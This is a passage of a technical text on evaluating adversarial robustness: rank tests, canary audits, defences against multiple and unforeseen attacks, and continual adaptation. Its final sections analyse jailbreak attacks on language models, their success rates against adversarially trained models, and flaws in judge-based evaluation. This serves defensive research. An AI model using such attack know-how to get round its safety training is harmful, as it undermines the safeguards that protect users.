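The Mann–Whitney rank test uses only the order of the results. With five networks per method, its lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079, which occurs only when all five networks of one method beat all five of the other. Simple-PAT's networks did this in 13 of 16 comparisons. Luck might produce one such result among 16, but it is very unlikely to produce 13.

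The three exceptions were all on surface angles, where one Simple-PAT network had a worst error of 44.3° and the other four had worst errors between 19.1° and 28.3°. Nugent and Deng calculated that, with this much variation, a study with five seeds would detect a 1.5-fold difference only a third of the time. When they repeated the study with 15 seeds, the average was again 27°, and Simple-PAT was now significantly better than every alternative (p ≤ 0.002).

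However, two of the 15 Simple-PAT networks had worst errors above 40°. A rank test shows which algorithm tends to do better, but the game depends on how often an algorithm meets a threshold. If the threshold were 40°, Simple-PAT would have failed in 13% of these runs, and 15 runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. On the scenes where the bad networks failed, other Simple-PAT networks had an average error of only 15.7°, so the failures seem specific to individual runs. A developer could therefore train three networks, search each for failures and keep the best. At a 13% failure rate, all three would be bad only about 0.2% of the time, if bad runs are independent and the search finds the failures. This procedure would be a different A_train and would need its own evaluation.

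The comparison also depends on the search being about equally effective against every method. Nugent and Deng claim only to report the worst errors their procedure found, because no finite search can rule out a worse image. In the complex chair scenes, testing networks on one another's worst images raised Simple-PAT's average by 59%, from 0.55 to 0.87, and raised the average for random images with the better optimiser by 31%. The direct search had therefore missed more of Simple-PAT's failures. Simple-PAT still had a large lead after the correction, and its advantage over the next-best method changed by less than 1% on every task over the last quarter of the search budget.

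The design of the generators also affected the results. In earlier versions of the chair and pose tasks, small changes to the settings could change a scene abruptly, which made failures harder to find. Simple-PAT was significantly better in only six of 12 comparisons on those versions, compared with all 12 on the final ones. Its advantage may be smaller on tasks where failures are hard to find.

### Auditing a training algorithm with mislabelled examples

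Another way to study a training algorithm is to alter its training data and see how the resulting model changes. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller adapt a method from privacy research, in which auditors plant unusual examples, called canaries, in the training set. Their audit on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Train a reference model on the original data. For each training image, compute the margin m, which is the correct class's score minus the runner-up's. Then estimate the lowest margin an attacker could reach as m − ε‖∇m‖₁. This is the worst-case margin of a linear classifier, with the gradient of m in place of the weights.
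2. Take the 500 images with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set, and change their labels to the runner-up class.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the altered dataset.
4. Find the canaries to which the network gives the changed label, and use 20 steps of PGD to push each one back toward its original label.

With the kind of training Mądry and colleagues introduced, the network learned the changed label for 67.4% of the canaries. The attack restored the original label for 91.10% of these canaries at a budget of 8/255, and for 61.13% at 4/255. The usual attack success rate, measured on correctly classified test images, was 36.82%.

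The two rates describe different populations, although Jung and Szyller interpret the gap between them as evidence of failures that standard tests miss. The 36.82% rate is for test images that the network classifies correctly, while the 91.10% rate is for training images that are mislabelled, close to the decision boundary and already misclassified. Restoring the original label corrects the network's answer, so it adds nothing to robust error and counts as a failure only under the prediction-change definition.

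Their control experiment supports this reading. They matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar estimated margin. The network gave the runner-up label to 119 of these 500 images, and the attack restored the correct label for 118 of them, or 99.16%. The high recovery rate therefore doesn't depend on the false labels. When an adversarially trained network misclassifies such an image, a small change to the image is usually enough to restore the correct label.

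The recovery rate is also a poor way to rank defences, because it leaves out canaries whose changed labels the network didn't learn:

| Training method | Canaries learned | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61.4% |
| MART | 80.6% | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 98.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |

PGD training looks worst in the third column and best in the fourth. The three methods also used different learning rates, weight decays and training lengths, so the table can't show the effect of the objective alone.

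The finding held across three training seeds, where the recovery rate for PGD training was 91.10%, 88.99% and 88.45%. But the recovery rate depends on how firmly the network has learned the false labels. In a separate experiment, including each canary ten times instead of once raised the share of canaries learned from 25.0% to 60.2% and lowered the recovery rate from 65.6% to 35.9%.

In privacy research, a canary can refute a guarantee that is supposed to hold for every dataset. Adversarial training has no such guarantee, so a high recovery rate doesn't refute anything. The audited network also isn't the one a developer would get from the original data. Certified defences come with guarantees that a single counterexample could refute. When Jung and Szyller audited randomised smoothing and a method that combines CROWN with interval bounds, the canaries had much smaller certified radii than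 ordinary images, but no attack succeeded within a certified radius.

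## What if the attacks in use differ from those in training?

In the single-attack game, the attacker and the defender share the same attack space T. A real attacker can use a kind of alteration that the defender never trained on, and adversarial training often protects poorly against those. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. It classified 50.7% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks but only 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can move twelve of an image's 3,072 colour values across their whole range, far more than the 0.03 allowed in training.

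Models are often less accurate against attacks that differ from those used in training. For ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower.

### Error over several attack spaces

Let K be a set of k attack spaces, and let P_T be the ideal attack within the space T. Dai and colleagues give three ways to define the robust error of a model M over K:

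- **Average:** E of [ (1/k) · Σ over T in K of ℓ(M(P_T(x, y, M)), y) ]
- **Worst case:** E of [ max over T in K of ℓ(M(P_T(x, y, M)), y) ]
- **Composed:** E of [ max over sequences of attacks from K of ℓ(M(x′), y) ], where x′ is the result of applying the sequence to x, each attack starting from the previous one's output

The worst-case error is the ordinary robust error for the union of the spaces. Papers usually report one minus this error and call it union accuracy.

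The average and the worst case can rank models differently. Here are three invented models facing two attacks:

| Model | Error under attack 1 | Error under attack 2 | Inputs that both attacks break | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 80% |

Model A has a lower average error than model B but a higher worst-case error. Models B and C have the same error under each attack, but C's worst-case error is twice as high because the two attacks fool it on different inputs. The worst-case error therefore can't be calculated from the error under each attack alone. Readers may also need to check what a paper means by "union", because *Generalist++* (2025) uses the word for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. For model C, that average would be 60%, while the true union accuracy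 is 20%.

Composed error can be higher still. In the toy classifier sign(2·x₁ − x₂), suppose one attack can change x₁ by up to 0.25 and another can change x₂ by up to 0.4. They lower a margin by at most 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. The point (0.5, 0.4) has a margin of 0.6, so neither attack alone can change its classification, but applying one after the other can. With each attack used at most once, the worst-case error on the four points is 1/4 and the composed error is 2/4.

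Dai and colleagues favour the worst-case and composed errors for security, since an attacker who finds a weakness will probably keep using it. The average error makes more sense if the defender knows how often each attack will occur.

### Training on several attacks at once

The simplest methods run a separate PGD search for each attack space. The AVG method trains on all the resulting inputs, and the MAX method trains only on the one with the highest loss. If PGD always found the true maximum, MAX would be the same as adversarial training on the union of the attack spaces.

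Maini and colleagues instead proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which runs one search over all the spaces. At each step, it computes the gradient once and uses it to find one candidate move per norm, projected onto that norm's ball. It then continues from the candidate with the highest loss.

For the toy point (0.5, 0.4), suppose the budgets are 0.15 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.35 in the ℓ1 norm, with steps of 0.1. An ℓ1 step spends everything on the most useful coordinate, here x₁. The search goes as follows:

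| Step | Score after the ℓ∞ move | Score after the ℓ1 move | Move kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | ℓ∞ |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | ℓ1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.025 | ℓ1 (the answer is now wrong) |

An ℓ∞ search alone would never succeed, because the score at the edge of its ball is 0.15, while an ℓ1 search alone would need a fourth step.

On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues tested each trained network on 1,000 images with many attacks and ten restarts for most of them:

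| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD's ℓ∞ accuracy was less than three points below that of the ℓ∞-trained network, and its union accuracy was three times as high. MAX did worse than AVG even though it trains for the union directly, so the problem seems to be in the optimisation. On MNIST, MAX did better than AVG, with a union accuracy of 42.1% against 34.9%, and MSD reached 58.4%. Many of the MAX and AVG networks on MNIST had masked gradients. Nearly all of them scored above 50% against gradient attacks, but much lower against an attack that uses no gradients.

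Progress since then has been gradual. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, start from two networks, one trained against ℓ1 attacks and one against ℓ∞ attacks, and use MSD to train a curve of networks between them. They pick four networks from the curve, each with different strengths, and copy a few of their layers into one model as "experts". A small router chooses an expert for each input. Union accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 18.23%, from 15.86% for the best earlier method they tested. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it rose by 2.13 points.

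An attacker could also target the router, since an altered input might go to an expert that is weak against that alteration. Zhang and Wang therefore use only networks whose worst-norm accuracy is within two points of the best on the curve. They test with AutoAttack. A hard switch between experts gives gradient attacks no information about how to change the router's choice, so it would be useful to test an attack designed for the router as well.

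Adding more kinds of attack to training doesn't always help. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and measures how training on one changes robustness to others, starting from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most "semantic" attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. Across all the pairs measured, the losses in robustness outweighed the gains.

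### Attacks the defender did not anticipate

A defender can train only on attacks someone has thought of. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates the set of attacks that may occur from the learner's "knowledge set", the attacks that the training algorithm may use. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including colour changes, small shifts of pixels and elastic distortions. No model had trained on all 180 combinations.

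Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the benchmark scores models by a "competitiveness ratio", which is a model's accuracy under an attack divided by the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack, times 100. If the small network gets 50% and the model gets 40%, the ratio is 80. The highest average ratio was 67.76, for a model trained on three norms with extra data. The highest worst-case ratio was 3.30.

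Dai and colleagues' 2024 paper quotes that last figure as 3.3% robustness, but it is the model's accuracy under that attack as a percentage of the specialist's. Since the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the model's was at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. But even an ideal model might score well below 100% on this measure, because each attack has its own specialist and perhaps no single network can match them all.

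Methods that help against known attacks didn't reliably help against unforeseen ones. A million extra synthetic images raised a small network's average ratio but left its worst-case ratio about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, apparently because of the elastic attacks. Larger networks often did worse than smaller ones.

There are two main approaches to unforeseen attacks. One is to train on a broad attack space, such as all images that a learned measure of visual similarity rates as close to the original. The two best worst-case ratios in the benchmark came from models trained this way. The other is to make the network's scores less sensitive to changes in general. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, add this penalty to the training loss:

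λ · average over x of [ max over x′ in T(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ]

where h(x) is the list of scores for all the classes and λ sets the penalty's strength. They prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of two such averages, one per attack, plus a term for sampling error. The proof needs a loss that is bounded and has no jumps. The count of mistakes jumps at the decision boundary and cross-entropy has no upper limit, so strictly it covers neither, though it would cover a capped cross-entropy.

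In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had a union accuracy of 1.31% over twelve attacks. The penalty raised this to 5.52%. A version that needs less computation, because it uses random noise instead of a search for x′, raised it to 8.36% but cut clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%. Both union accuracies are improvements, but they remain below the 10% expected from random guessing. These figures can't be compared directly with the 3.30, because the attacks and the measure differ. Much of the later work tests even fewer attacks, often only those under three norms, so its higher union accuracies are not evidence of progress on the benchmark's wider problem.

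### Resilience

Dai and colleagues conclude that a single fixed model is unlikely to withstand every present and future attack. In the single-attack game, a defender who faces an unexpected attack loses. They propose judging a defence partly by how fast it recovers, which they call adversarial resilience.

Let K_attacker(t) be the attack spaces that the attacker knows at time t. The set can only grow. Suppose a new space enters it at time t′. A resilient defence must then meet four conditions, where "error" means robust error over the stated set, by whichever definition one has chosen:

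- **Old attacks:** the model in use at t′ has error at most δ_k over the spaces known before t′.
- **New attack:** the same model has error at most δ_u, a looser threshold, once the new space is included.
- **Recovery:** within a period Δt, an updated model has error at most δ_k over all the spaces, including the new one.
- **Unaltered inputs:** every model has clean error at most δ_c.

The defender has to handle attacks that differ from those in training by using the altered inputs that arrive after deployment, usually without their correct labels or the clean originals. There may be only a few of these inputs, although adversarial training normally needs a lot of data.

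A more serious objection is that learning from test inputs makes poisoning possible. An attacker who knows that the defender trains on incoming data can send inputs chosen to make the next model worse.

### The continual game

Dai and colleagues avoid this problem with a simpler game, which they call continual adaptive robustness. The defender also has a knowledge set, K_defender(t), and learns the definition of a new attack space instead of just seeing examples. It can then alter its original training images, whose labels it trusts, and train on the results, so the attacker's inputs never enter the training data.

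The game follows the steps of the single-attack game, except that the defence algorithm outputs a model for every time t and the attacker may use any space in K_attacker(t). Clean error must always be at most δ_c. The limit on robust error depends on the situation:

| Situation at time t | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The attacker has a space that the defender doesn't know | Error over K_attacker at most δ_u |
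| The defender learned of a new space less than Δt ago | Error over K_defender at most δ_u |
| Neither | Error over K_defender at most δ_k |

The single-attack game is the special case in which both knowledge sets contain only the space T and never change. The attacker has no secret attack and the defender never learns a new one, so only the last row applies. With one space, the average and worst-case errors both equal the ordinary robust error. The defender can deploy the same model at all times, and wins if its robust error is at most δ_k and its clean error is at most δ_c. Setting δ_k = δ_r recovers the original conditions, with the ideal attack in place of a particular procedure.

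If both sets stay fixed and equal but contain several spaces, the game describes training on several known attacks. If the attacker's fixed set covers alterations that the defender's set doesn't, the game describes unforeseen attacks.

The simplification requires someone, such as a research group that publishes its findings or the company's own security team, to discover each new attack and describe it well enough to train on. If the security team works out the description from logged inputs, an attacker may still be able to mislead it. The strict threshold also applies only while the attacker has no secret attack, which nobody can check. The 2025 paper by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues uses a more practical version, which measures error only over attacks the defender knows and counts time from when the defender discovers one.

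### Updating a robust model in sequence

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks, then introduced small pixel shifts, ℓ∞ attacks and colour changes one after another. After introducing each one, they fine-tuned the network (trained it further from its current parameters) for ten passes through the data.

When the network trained only on the new attack, it quickly forgot how to resist old ones. Training on pixel shifts lowered its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 69.70% to 45.45%, and then training on the ℓ∞ attack lowered its accuracy under pixel shifts from 54.50% to 11.17%. With the penalty on changes in the scores, the drops were smaller, from 69.84% to 62.22% and from 61.50% to 47.33%. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports that forgetting is worse when attacks go from difficult to easy.

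Mixing old attacks into the updates also reduces forgetting. One way is to draw a single attack for each batch, choosing attacks more often if the model has recently done badly on them. These are the results once the defender knows all four attacks:

| Training | Clean | Average | Union | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four from scratch, MAX | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |
| All four from scratch, AVG | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.6 |
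| In sequence, MAX | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.8 |
| In sequence, one attack per batch, with penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.9 |

The first and last rows are a real example of the two measures giving different rankings. MAX training from scratch has the best union accuracy but the worst average.

The penalty made updating faster and gave the network some protection against a new attack before it was updated. The last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. When the pixel-shift attack first appeared, before any update, the network trained with the penalty had 48.23% accuracy against that attack, compared with 2.08% for the ordinary ℓ2-trained network. In the game's terms, the penalty allows a shorter Δt and a lower δ_u. It didn't improve the final union accuracy, which was slightly higher for sequential MAX training without the penalty in the same total time. On CIFAR-100 and on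 a ten-class subset of ImageNet, however, training from scratch on all the attacks did better than updating in sequence.

### Language models have two attack spaces

Dai and colleagues list language models among the systems that need resilience, because nobody can write down every way of rewording a request. Adversarial training of these models also usually draws its attacks from a different space than the one available to users.

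A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. Let e(x) be the embeddings of a prompt x. The two spaces are:

- **Text:** T_text(x) is the set of other prompts a user could type to make the same request.
- **Embeddings:** T_emb(x) is the set of all e(x) + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Developers train in the embedding space because it is continuous, so an attack like PGD can follow the gradient. Searching over text is far slower because words can't be changed by small amounts. But attacks in the embedding space can miss changes that users could make to the text, and include changes that they couldn't. Suppose a vocabulary had two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1. A ball of radius 0.3 around either one would not contain the other, so no user could type any of the altered embeddings the attack tried. The only change a user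 could make, swapping one token for the other, would lie outside the ball.

The label needs replacing as well. An image has one correct label, but a request has many acceptable answers. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use an indicator h(y) that is 1 if the response y is harmful and 0 otherwise. Robust error becomes

E over harmful requests x of [ max over x′ in T(x) of h(M(x′)) ]

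If the model samples its responses, h(M(x′)) becomes the probability of a harmful response. A model that refuses everything has a robust error of zero, so testers also measure how often the model answers harmless requests and use this rate in place of clean accuracy.

Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts the usual training loop to this setting. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful response y and a refusal r:

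1. Search for an embedding change δ that raises log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ), where p is the probability the model gives to a response.
2. Hold δ fixed and change the model's parameters to lower the same quantity.
3. On ordinary prompts, penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities, so that it stays useful.

Hu and colleagues set the radius of the ball to infinity, so T_emb has no boundary. In practice, only the number of search steps limits the attacks the model trains against.

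### The gap between training prompts and real prompts

Robustness to embedding changes partly carries over to text attacks. For Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model, continuous adversarial training cut the success rate of one text attack from 99% to 0%, but another attack still succeeded on 88% of the test requests.

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the gap between the worst-case loss on the training prompts (the empirical robust risk) and the worst-case loss on all the prompts that might occur (the population robust risk). The gap can be wide because a small set of training prompts covers language poorly. For images, ε limits the size of a change and so separates an altered input from a new one. Text has no such clear line, so a reworded request could equally be a new prompt from the distribution or a member of T_text(x), the set of altered versions of the original prompt x.

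Their remedy is to generate more varied training prompts with a diffusion language model, which learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses. They produced 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 that worked best against the undefended model, and ran continuous adversarial training on those. They then tested on 100 behaviours from a separate benchmark, with five attacks. A behaviour counts as a failure if any attack succeeds:

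| Training of Llama3-8B | Failures under any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT, which trains on both embedding and text attacks | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts and embedding attack | 36% | 46.4% |

With only 100 behaviours, the sampling error on the 36% is about ±9 points, which is small compared with the gap. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, failures fell to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT. The last two rows show that both parts of the method matter. The harmless requests look dangerous, and the robust models refuse more than half of them.

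Most of the improvement comes from one attack, which also draws its prompts from a diffusion language model. It succeeded 77% to 88% of the time against the earlier defences in the table and 32% of the time against the new one. On the other four attacks, the new method did about as well as plain continuous adversarial training. The new defence had therefore trained on prompts much like those in the attack behind most of its improvement, so the result is better evidence of robustness to a known attack than to unforeseen ones.

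Hu and colleagues also prove that the risk on generated prompts is within 2Bτ of the population risk, where B is the maximum size of the loss and τ is the average total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1) between the generator's prompts for a given response and real ones. If the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, B is 1, so the bound is useless once τ reaches 1/2, and nobody knows τ for real language. The bound also applies to unfiltered prompts, whereas training used the best 16 in 1,000. Filtering improved robustness to the diffusion-based attack, which was 78% after training on the best 16 prompts and 39% after training on the worst 16, at an equal rate of answering harmless requests.

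### When a model judges the answers

For images, a program checks whether the answer matches the label, but testers usually use another model, called the judge, to classify a language model's responses as harmful or not. Hu and colleagues' judge scores each response from 0 to 1, and any response scoring above 0.5 counts as harmful.

Suppose that an attack really succeeds on a share s of requests, and that the judge wrongly flags a share a of harmless responses and misses a share b of harmful ones. The expected measured rate is

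s·(1 − b) + (1 − s)·a

With s = 20%, a = 5% and b = 10%, the measured error is 22%. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel here, but they may not in other cases. Unlike a failed search, a judge's false alarms can make a model look less robust than it is, so the measured error is no longer a lower limit on the true error, even without sampling error.

When an attack counts as successful if any one of many attempts works, the judge's false alarms add up. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model that gives 50 responses to a request has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the judge's mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the effect smaller.

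Testers can estimate a and b by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompt-response pairs. A sample of that size gives only rough error rates. If half the responses were harmless and a judge flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

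Hu and colleagues used the same judge to select their training prompts and to score the final test. If the judge misses a kind of harmful response, prompts that produce it will tend to be left out of training, and the test won't count it as a failure. Scoring the same responses with a different judge, or with people, would show how much of the drop from 77% to 36% depends on the choice of judge.
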